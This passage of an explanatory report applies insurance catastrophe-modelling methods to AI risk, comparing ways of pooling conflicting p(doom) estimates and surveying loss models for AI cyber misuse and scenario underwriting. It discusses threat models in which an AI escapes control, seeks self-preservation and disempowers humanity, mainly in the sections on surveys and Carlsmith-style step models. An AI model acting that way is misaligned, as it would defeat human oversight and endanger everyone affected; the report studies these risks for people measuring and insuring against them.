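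The researchers calculated how much extra cover from a public backstop would reduce the participants' combined cost of bearing the risk. The first billion of cover is worth about 27 million under the first vendor's model and 50 million, or 1.86 times as much, under the worst of the three models. But once the backstop reaches 21.5 billion, the value of another billion under the worst model drops from 34 million to 6 million, which is less than the 19 million it is worth under the first vendor's model. This happens because the backstop has removed so much of the extreme risk that the second vendor's model, with its more frequent moderate losses, has become the worst case. Preparing for the worst model can therefore mean buying less of some kinds of protection.

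Bernard and colleagues also point out that a mixture of models can look riskier than any of the models alone. This can happen if the insurer sets capital by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst years, here the worst 1%. Suppose one model gives a 2% chance of losing 100, and another gives a 0.5% chance of losing 200. The expected shortfall is 100 in both. An equal frequency blend has a 1% chance of losing 100 and a 0.25% chance of losing 200. Its worst 1% of years consists of 0.25% with a loss of 200 and 0.75% with a loss of 100, for an average of 125. The insurer would therefore hold more capital under the frequency blend than under either model. This can't happen if the insurer sets capital by the 200-year loss, because the frequency blend's 200-year loss always lies between those of the models.

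*Optimal Dividend, Reinsurance, and Capital Injection for Collaborating Business Lines* (2026) models an insurer with two lines of business and finds that the company is worth less when both lines plan for the worst case than when neither is averse to ambiguity.

In *Model Combination in Risk Sharing under Ambiguity*, Kroell, Jaimungal and Pesenti (2026) study an insurer that gives each model a weight but also considers other loss distributions, with a penalty that increases with their distance from the weighted models. They prove that this problem has the same solution as one with a single composite model. The composite is very different from a frequency blend. To build it, they average the reciprocals of the models' probabilities, take the reciprocal of that average, then rescale the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

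In the earlier flood example, where the annual chance of a flood is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the composite probability for one year is only 0.19%, while the frequency blend gives 1%. The insurer's caution comes from searching for unfavourable distributions around the composite, so using the composite curve for another purpose would be dangerous. Losses under the composite no longer follow a Poisson process, so an ordinary event loss table can't represent them.

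Kroell and colleagues tested the method on Spanish motor insurance, using 101 models fitted to the same set of claims. The method requires that the models not differ vastly and that they agree on which losses are possible. Models fitted to samples of the same claims easily meet these conditions, but rival hurricane models might not.

### When one curve is enough

An insurer calculating an expected loss, for a single layer or a whole portfolio, needs only the average across the models, which a frequency blend gives correctly. One curve may also be enough for a small one-year contract that couldn't threaten the company, as long as the insurer doesn't sell thousands of others that depend on the same doubtful assumption.

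A blend is also safe if the models would lead to nearly the same decision and don't share the same errors. In the earlier example with 400,000 simulated years, the two models' 250-year losses were $24.1 million and $21.9 million. An insurer could cover both by holding 5% more than the blend, so there is little reason to argue about α. The 10,000-year losses were $93.6 million and $253.6 million, so the choice of rule would matter a great deal there.

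A blended curve is a poor basis for setting capital if one of the credible models implies a much higher chance of ruin than the insurer intended. It is also a poor basis for a multi-year contract if the insurer can change the price or cover after a disaster, because the blend doesn't show how much a disaster would change the estimate.

An insurer can check for the first problem by taking the capital calculated from the blend and working out the chance of ruin under each model separately. This doesn't require choosing an α or ranking the models. For the two exponential models, the insurer's board would see 0.08% and 0.92% next to the blended 0.5%, along with the $12 million a year it would cost to bring the 0.92% down to the limit.

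## Pooling conflicting probabilities of AI catastrophe

Published estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, often called p(doom), vary much more than those from rival hurricane models. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, tabulate figures from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) through 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). The highest is at least 9,500 times the lowest, whereas the estimates of a 250-year Florida hurricane loss differed by a factor of about three. The list comes from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and is drawn from remarks that well-known people made in different settings. Surveys are a better starting point because they put the same question to many people.

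### What recent surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, which had 339 members when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from May and June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave estimates for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

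| Catastrophe by the end of | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments) gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

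*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and then revise. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm for each AI risk they knew about. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The highest chance was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk.

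*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, of whom 111 responded. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements but did not give probabilities. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think we could always switch it off, while others expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation.

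Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. But the correlation between knowing the concept and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Reading a short article on AI risk changed opinions very little.

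A 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues shows how much the choice between median and mean matters. They asked AI researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 answers to this wording.

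### Do the figures measure the same thing?

Before blending, an insurer checks that its models cover the same perils and policy terms. The AI estimates fail this check in several ways.

The probabilities describe different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's catastrophe would kill about 800 million people, while Saeri and colleagues' threshold is a million deaths or $100 billion. The dollar threshold is lower than the $171 billion that Verisk expects natural disasters to cost property insurers in an average year. Grace's wording includes permanent disempowerment, so it covers a future in which nobody dies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and recovery is still possible, but a person could count as affected by losing a job. Averaging probabilities for these different outcomes would repeat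 the mistake of blending a hurricane model that includes storm surge with one that leaves it out.

The time horizons also differ. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50% for human extinction, with no stated horizon, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Converting one horizon to another requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. A 21.5% chance in every five-year period would give 97% over 75 years. The panel's rapid-progress medians imply an annual chance of about 0.2% until 2050 and 0.1% afterwards, though this may not be the view of any single panellist.

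Disagreement about AI risk partly reflects differences in timing and definitions. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. But for a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

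Finally, many estimates depend on an assumption about policy or technology. Williams's 70% applies if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Saeri and colleagues described "pragmatic" safeguards only briefly, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. Combining the Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid forecasts into one would require a probability for each scenario. An earlier report gave a figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030, but this was the panellists' prediction of what share of the panel would later say that events most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute changed the wording after a reader pointed out that the figure wasn't a probability, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records.

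Even small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that median forecasts moved by more than 69 years when researchers asked about the full automation of labour instead of machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person.

The figures have also already been pooled in different ways. Saeri and colleagues report means and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, which may explain some of the gap between 21.5% and 1%.

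### Pooling 0.1%, 5% and 50%

Suppose three forecasters pass the check. They all estimate the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if governments add no new rules, and their answers are 0.1%, 5% and 50%.

The arithmetic mean of 0.1%, 5% and 50% is 18.4%, and the median is 5%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. The three odds are 0.001, 0.0526 and 1. The cube root of their product is 0.0375, which converts back to a probability of 0.0375/1.0375, or 3.6%.

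The conversion to odds is necessary because the geometric means of probabilities don't generally sum to 100%. Here the geometric mean is 2.9% for a catastrophe and 78% for no catastrophe, which leaves 19% unaccounted for.

The table shows how each rule responds when one forecaster becomes more extreme.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 50% | 18.4% | 5% | 3.6% |
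| 0.0001%, 5%, 50% | 18.3% | 5% | 0.37% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 99.9% | 35.0% | 5% | 27.3% |

If the lowest of three forecasts drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, the geometric mean falls by a factor of ten, while the arithmetic mean hardly changes. The geometric mean's sensitivity is a strength if the forecaster knows enough to tell those two probabilities apart, and a weakness otherwise.

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one forecaster is right and each is equally likely to be the one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of one expert who says 10%, another who says 1%, and a listener who has no idea which to trust. The listener treats the two as equally likely to be right, so the answer is 5.5%. This is the same calculation as for the building that is equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 1.9% chance of flooding. The geometric mean of odds would give the listener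 3.2%.

The geometric mean does better than the arithmetic mean if the forecasters have seen the same evidence but misjudge the odds by random factors. Suppose the evidence supports 1%, but one forecaster's odds are ten times too high and another's are ten times too low. Their forecasts are then 9.2% and 0.1%. The geometric mean recovers the 1%, while the arithmetic mean is 4.6%.

Supporters of the geometric mean also point out that it gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, both orders give 7.0%. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 25.5% and pooling first gives 31.0%. This objection to the arithmetic mean is weaker than it looks, because the weights should change too. The forecaster at 50% expected such a discovery more than the others did and so deserves more weight afterwards. With that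 correction, updating first also gives 31.0%.

The median assumes less about the forecasters' errors, and a careless or dishonest answer at either end can't move it far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants, but the questions tested were short-term. For a rare catastrophe, the median has the same drawback as the median branch of an earthquake logic tree, because a median of 5% stays at 5% whether the most worried forecaster gives 6% or 99%.

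For AI catastrophe, the arithmetic mean is easier to justify when the figure will be used to calculate an expected loss. Field's results suggest that people disagree partly because they have different pictures of what AI is, which makes them more like rival catastrophe models than noisy readings of one instrument. The argument is incomplete because all three could be wrong. The geometric mean remains reasonable for a panel of similar people who differ mainly in how they turn a shared view into a number.

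### Pushing the pool away from 50%

Some forecasters also extremise the pooled probability, which means pushing it further from 50% by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. Squaring the odds in the three-forecaster example lowers the estimate from 3.6% to 0.14%.

The argument for making a pooled forecast more extreme is that each forecaster may know something the others don't. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that cuts the odds by a factor of four. Each will say 20%. Someone with both pieces would cut the odds by a factor of sixteen and arrive at 5.9%. Averaging the two answers gives 20%, but squaring the pooled odds gives 5.9%. If both forecasters had found the same piece of evidence, 20% would already be right and squaring would count that evidence twice.

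The starting point matters as much as the overlap in evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 1%, and each finds separate evidence that quadruples the odds. Each now estimates 3.9%, and the correct combined estimate is 13.9%. Squaring the odds gives 0.16%, which moves the estimate in the wrong direction, because squaring pushes estimates away from 50%. The adjustment should push them away from the shared starting point, which is 1% in this example.

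Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no agreed starting point, and they have mostly read the same arguments. Extremising their answers is therefore hard to defend, though it can help when forecasters hold different information.

### One threshold and no severity axis

The arithmetic mean of the three estimates is a frequency blend (the linear pool) at a single point. Take the loss to be the share of humanity killed within five years, and set the threshold x at 10%. Each forecaster has supplied a value of EP(x) for the period to 2100, and the equally weighted blend is

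EP(10%) = (0.1% + 5% + 50%)/3 = 18.4%.

A severity blend is impossible here because it would average the forecasters' losses at the same probability, and they have only given probabilities for the same loss. None of them has estimated, for example, the death toll that has a 1% chance of being exceeded. Two forecasters who both answer 5% may also disagree about severity, if one expects such a catastrophe to kill 15% of humanity and the other expects extinction.

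Asking the same people about several thresholds would supply the missing severity axis. The Forecasting Research Institute came close by asking for the probability of a disaster that kills 50 people and of one that kills 800 million. But the two answers don't lie on one curve, because the smaller disaster can also qualify by causing $100 billion of damage, and the 62% estimate isn't conditional on either slow or rapid progress.

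### What could the weights rest on?

The three forecasters were given equal weights only for convenience. The obvious alternative is to give more weight to people whose earlier forecasts came true. This can be tested on the 2022 tournament, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI achieved gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. On three other AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual results 2 to 3.5 times the probability that superforecasters did. The four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they are not, because faster progress in language models probably lies behind all four. Together they are closer to one piece of evidence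 than to four.

The superforecasters did better on other subjects. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Accuracy on these questions also had close to zero correlation with views on long-term risk, so weighting the participants by their scores would not clearly raise or lower the pooled estimate. Track records still have some value, because a forecaster who repeatedly underestimates AI progress has probably misjudged something relevant to the risk. But predicting a test score is very different from predicting whether a society can control an AI system.

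The number of experts is a poor guide to how much they know between them, because errors they share don't average out. The same is true of vendors' models that use the same hurricane record. If the errors of Saeri and colleagues' 272 experts had a pairwise correlation of only 0.3, the panel would be equivalent to about 3.3 independent experts. The 0.3 is an illustration, but the Delphi method does make participants' final answers less independent, because it shows them each other's answers to help them correct misunderstandings.

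The 95% interval around the 21.5% average, from 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how much that average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It does not account for the possibility that the experts are all wrong in the same way, just as the simulation error in a catastrophe model does not account for errors in the model itself.

The choice of respondents may affect a pooled estimate more than the choice of weights. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that the experts in their study rated only the risks they specialised in. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median estimate of about 50% among the audience at a Harvard event, ten times the median among the researchers Grace surveyed, though the question wording and date also differed.

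Uneven response rates affect the mean and the median differently. Suppose 20% of a profession puts the risk at 30% and everyone else puts it at 1%, so the true average is 6.8%. If the worried group is three times as likely to reply, it will make up 43% of the responses and raise the mean to 13.4%. The median will stay at 1%, but it would jump to 30% if the worried group made up more than half of the responses. Reweighting the responses to match the whole profession would fix this, but it would require knowing the mix of opinion among those who didn't reply.

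*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not base policy on these estimates, but that producing them is acceptable as an academic exercise and may help private companies. The lack of evidence for any set of weights is a good reason not to present 18.4% as a measurement, but a weaker reason to ignore the estimates, because a government that does nothing is also acting on a view of the risk.

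### Distributions over the steps to catastrophe

Some researchers break the risk into steps and estimate the probability of each. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates adapts a six-step model by Joseph Carlsmith. The model covers only AI that escapes control, not AI that someone deliberately gives a catastrophic task. For a catastrophe to occur, someone must invent human-level AI, there must be strong incentives to use it, and safe versions must be harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. The AI must then gain the means to do great damage, grow until it disempowers humanity, and thereby cause an existential catastrophe.

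Bates surveyed 42 people, of whom 14 considered themselves experts. The average answers for the six steps were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%. The essay's headline figure, however, is 1.6%.

Bates replaced the average for each step with a distribution that reflects the range of opinion. A simulation draws a value for every step, multiplies them to get the risk in one possible world, and repeats this many times. One low value is enough to make the product low, so most simulated worlds have a low risk, and more than half are below 3%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the risk across all the simulated worlds.

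A simplified version shows how the choice of summary affects the result. Suppose each of the six steps independently has a probability of either 98% or 6%, with 98% three times as likely to be correct.

| Steps with the low value | Share of possible worlds | Risk in those worlds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 88.6% |
| One | 35.6% | 5.4% |
| Two | 29.7% | 0.33% |
| Three or more | 16.9% | 0.02% or less |

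The median risk is 5.4%, the geometric mean of the odds is 2.0%, and the arithmetic mean is 17.8%. Multiplying the six average probabilities of 75% also gives 17.8%, because the mean of a product of independent probabilities equals the product of their means. Replacing averages with distributions therefore can't by itself lower the overall chance of catastrophe, and most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from changing the summary statistic.

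Bates argues that people overestimate the risk because they find lopsided distributions hard to think about. That would follow if they were estimating the risk in a typical world, but the chance of a catastrophe is the arithmetic mean across worlds, because only one of them is real and nobody knows which. A reader of the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk* raised this problem, asking what interpretation would justify a geometric mean over worlds. Another replied that the geometric mean is a good default for pooling the forecasts of equally informed people, with exceptions. Simulated worlds are a clear exception because they are alternative possibilities, not forecasters.

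The distribution is still useful because it shows where the risk is concentrated, which the single figure of 17.8% does not. In the simplified version, 89% of the total risk comes from the 18% of worlds in which every step has its high value. Research that could show whether even one step is low would therefore be extremely valuable, and Bates recommends spending more on it.

The result also depends on the steps forming a chain in which every link must hold. If there were two independent chains like the one in the table, the overall risk would be 32%. Growiec and Prettner's model has two such routes. AI can take over with the wrong goals, or it can start with the right goals and later fail to correct them. Setting all four of the model's probabilities to 50% gives 12.5% for the first route and 6.25% for the second. Marco Grossi (2025) similarly argues in *What are the odds?* that someone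 with no opinion about the individual layers of protection against AI should estimate a higher risk than first appears, because of how the layers relate to each other.

### The chance that a tiny estimate is wrong

Very low estimates raise a further problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were considering physicists' assurances that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth. If an argument shows that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, that figure applies only if the argument is sound. The full probability is

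P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

However small the argument's own estimate is, the total can't be lower than the second term, which is the chance that the argument is flawed times the risk if it is.

Growiec and Prettner show how someone might arrive at a p(doom) of 0.01%. Using their own illustrative values, not LeCun's, they assume a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 1% chance each of takeover, wrong goals and a later failure to correct them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the view behind all three 1% figures is mistaken and that each should be 50%. The risk in that case is 18.75%, so the total is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 18.75%, or 0.95%, which is 95 times the original estimate. Lowering the 0.01% to 0.001% would then barely change the total.

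The same caution applies to catastrophe models that give losses for return periods of more than a million years. An insurer can't be confident in a one-in-a-million estimate if there is a 1% chance that the model has the wrong vulnerability curve.

This argument doesn't show that the risk from AI is high, because the result depends on the probability used if the reasoning behind a low estimate is wrong. A sceptic can reasonably say that this probability is also small. If it were 0.02% instead of 18.75%, the total would hardly rise above 0.01%. High estimates can be wrong too. Someone who gives 95%, but allows a 20% chance that the reasoning is flawed and the risk is really 5%, should say 77%. The proportional change is much smaller, though, so the correction matters most for people who give very low figures.

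The possibility of a flawed argument also affects the choice of pooling rule. Suppose the forecaster at 0.1% ignored this possibility, and now puts the chance of a flaw at 5% and the risk of catastrophe if there is one at 10%. The corrected estimate is 0.6%. The arithmetic mean of the three forecasts rises only from 18.4% to 18.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds rises from 3.6% to 6.4%. Anyone who uses the geometric mean should therefore ask the most confident forecasters whether their figures already include the chance that they are wrong.

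## Building loss models for AI harm

A catastrophe model's loss curve comes from a table of events, each with a rate and a range of losses, so people can trace an estimate to particular assumptions and work out how much a safeguard would lower it. They can't do either with a pooled estimate such as 18.4%, which has no such table. Several groups have recently tried to build similar models for AI. The most detailed work concerns cyberattacks, where AI already does some harm and researchers can measure it in dollars.

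### From an attack to an expected loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure with six steps.

1. Choose the scenarios. In the cyber example, combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities. The modellers drop the implausible ones and keep a few that are common or that AI seems likely to change.
2. Break each scenario into four parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself a chain of steps, and the attack fails if any necessary step fails.
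3. Estimate the parameters as they would be without AI, using past cases and published statistics, and have a specialist check them.
4. Pick a measure of AI capability for each parameter. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), because anyone can rerun them cheaply on a new AI model.
5. Ask experts what each parameter would be if attackers had an AI that could reliably solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder. Repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
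6. Fit probability distributions to the answers and simulate the total.

The questions to experts follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each parameter and task, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their percentage confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and answer again separately.

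To test how well the baseline figures were checked, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it tested one person on figures for which some evidence exists. Nobody could run the same test on estimates of the effects of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

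In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random and takes every parameter from that expert. This produces a frequency blend with equal weights and keeps each expert's answers together, much as an insurer keeps simulated years whole when it combines two vendors' tables. An expert who expects many more attackers may also expect more of their attacks to succeed, and combining one expert's estimate of attackers with another's success rates would lose that link.

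### What nine experts and a language model estimated

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the procedure to nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable attackers. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. One scenario alone, ransomware against smaller businesses, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five different specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

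In seven of the nine scenarios, expected annual damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task. None of the four parameters accounted for most of the increase across scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, giving attackers AI lowered the expected damage. The language model's stated reason was that the AI tools of the time would get in the way of skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from how the simulation calculates averages. For parameters with no natural upper limit, it uses a distribution whose mean is

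(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value)/6.

Suppose the estimate without AI runs from 1 to 20, with a most likely value of 2 and a mean of 4.83. If the estimate with AI runs from 2 to 4, with a most likely value of 3, its mean is 3. The most likely value has risen by half, while the mean has fallen by 38%. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, as in this example.

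The human experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about the unbounded quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38, so some outliers were about as confident as anyone else, though they may have been right.

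The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of the other parameters were up to 70% lower, and these errors compound because the parameters are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage are each 70% too low, the expected loss is too low by a factor of 37. In the one scenario that both estimated, the human and simulated increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues accept that the language model's results may be systematically too low and advise against using any of the exact figures for decisions.

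### A spread around the average is not a loss curve

The simulation in the methodology paper draws one value for each parameter, multiplies them to get the *expected* annual damage, and repeats. The spread in the results shows how unsure the experts are about the average year, not how much one year might differ from another. The results are therefore not points on an EP curve, although the abstract describes them that way, with statements such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage.

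For example, suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. An attack that happens once a century and costs $2 billion has the same expected damage. If the experts were certain of these figures, the simulation would return $20 million every time in both cases. But if attacks arrive as a Poisson process, the standard deviation of annual losses is about $4.5 million in the first case and $200 million in the second. An insurer could pay for the frequent small losses out of premiums, but a single $2 billion loss might bankrupt it.

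A vendor's hurricane curve usually has the opposite gap, since it shows the randomness in events but omits much of the uncertainty about the model. The AI method could include both if an outer simulation drew the uncertain parameters and an inner one used them to draw a year's events. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension, which they left out to keep the first version simple. They also warn that their three-point estimates describe uncertainty about the mean and probably understate the total risk when a few extreme events cause much of the harm. They recommend modelling the tail separately.

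### Writing scenarios and pricing them separately

The cyber models start from kinds of attack that specialists already recognise. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on events that nobody has thought of. It sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. It then proposes a way to move events out of the last group. One team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often it would happen and what it would cost. The organisers add the result to a running estimate of total risk, publish it, and commission another scenario.

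Their model describes the losses from each type of catastrophe with a Lévy process, which here combines gradual drift, small random movements and sudden jumps:

X(t) = αt + σW(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N).

Here α is the drift, σW(t) the small movements, N the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z the loss from one of them. The catastrophes arrive as a Poisson process with annual rate λ and have a mean loss ξ. The method ignores the drift and small movements and takes λ × ξ as the expected annual loss from each type of catastrophe. The same calculation gives the AAL from an event loss table.

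An analyst who doesn't commission scenarios might still happen to think of an event that has never occurred. If the probability of that is π, the analyst's estimate of annual losses is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average, where λ is the event's annual rate and ξ is its cost. Suppose known accidents happen once every five years and cost $1 billion each, or $200 million a year. An event that has never occurred has a 1% annual rate and would cost $50 billion, which adds $500 million a year. If π is 20%, the analyst's estimate averages $300 million a year, but the expected loss is $700 million.

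Omitting the event affects the spread of annual losses even more. When events follow a Poisson process and their losses are random, the variance of the annual total is λ × (variance of the loss + ξ²). (One equation in the paper omits the square on ξ, but later ones include it.) If each event's loss is fixed, including the $50 billion event raises the standard deviation of the annual total from $0.45 billion to about $5 billion.

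These formulas assume that the procedure's estimate is correct and measure the analyst's error against it, so they don't prove that the procedure works. When Carpenter and colleagues allow the underwriters to make mistakes, they assume that the mistakes average to zero. If all the underwriters overestimate the same kind of event, commissioning more scenarios won't correct the error.

The argument for keeping writers and underwriters apart is that a frightening story can make an event seem likely, and the people who wrote it are badly placed to judge whether it is. The abstract presents this as a finding, but the model assumes independence from the start. The model adds the condition that underwriters reduce exaggerated fears only if their estimate of the rate falls quickly enough as the imagined loss grows. As printed, the condition requires a negative number to exceed a positive one, so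 it makes sense only if it refers to the size of the fall.

Suppose the writers raise the loss in the last example from $50 billion to $500 billion. The expected annual loss rises from $500 million to $5 billion if the underwriters leave the rate at 1%, but falls to $250 million if they cut the rate to 0.05%. Separating the two roles allows underwriters to be sceptical but doesn't ensure that they will be. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are as anxious as the writers. A single scenario can then push the total over a threshold at which a regulator would ban or delay an AI system, especially in the early rounds, when each scenario makes up a larger share of the estimate.

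Full independence would also prevent writing and underwriting from informing and refining each other over time, which the paper says they should do but leaves out of its model. A sensible compromise would be to let the underwriters ask for clarification, but have them record their estimates before the writers respond.

### The terrorism precedent

This proposal has a precedent in the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which shares the cost of extreme attacks between insurers and the government. In an annual data call, the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and requires insurers to estimate what they would pay. The 2026 scenario combines an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The Treasury has made 11 of these data calls, at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. *We Don't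 Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026), which has the same lead author as this proposal, proposes an AI version of the data call.

The data call collects losses from insurers but not rates, so an AI version could help fill in only the loss column of an event table. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the discipline of underwriting would give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. That depends on someone asking how likely those catastrophes are, so an AI version of the data call would need to add that question.

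Rates for such detailed scenarios are hard to define. An earlier data call described a radioactive bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 in the morning on a given date. The chance of exactly that event is practically zero. In a hurricane catalogue, each simulated storm represents a group of similar storms, and its rate is the rate for the group. A scenario writer would have to state which group of events each scenario represents and check that the groups don't overlap. Otherwise, underwriters might add up 50 tiny probabilities and miss most of the risk, or count the same risk several times.

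### What insurers and modelling firms offer

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), available on the website of the research group GovAI, is a plan for insuring AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It makes catastrophe modelling one of eight parts of an "insurance stack", alongside incident data, standards, contract design, risk selection, pricing, monitoring and claims management. It warns that many businesses depend on a few AI providers, so one failure could cause losses at all of them, and that traditional actuarial models will struggle to keep up with AI. A useful catastrophe model would therefore have to track which policyholders rely on the same provider and be updated often. The report argues that insurers could offer coverage with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

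For extreme events, such as the loss of control over an AI system, the same report suggests a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops. The report also describes a severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. This scenario has no rate, so nobody can place it on a loss curve.

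The report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, and its co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Critics have pointed out that AIUC would profit from a larger market for AI cover. The year before, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported on the company's insurance policy for such damage.

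Meanwhile, insurers are deciding what their existing policies cover. Rosanes reports that more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents may come from policies that neither include nor exclude it. Some insurers have added AI to their professional liability and cyber policies. Others can use a standard form, available since January 2026, to exclude certain injuries and damage caused by generative AI. An insurer can do either without a loss model, and the lack of one may make exclusion more appealing.

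CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, has published the beginnings of an event catalogue. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, sort AI losses into six families:

- legal exposure from how developers design and train a model
- bad information
- bad automated decisions
- physical harm
- attacks that use or exploit AI
- failures in the AI supply chain

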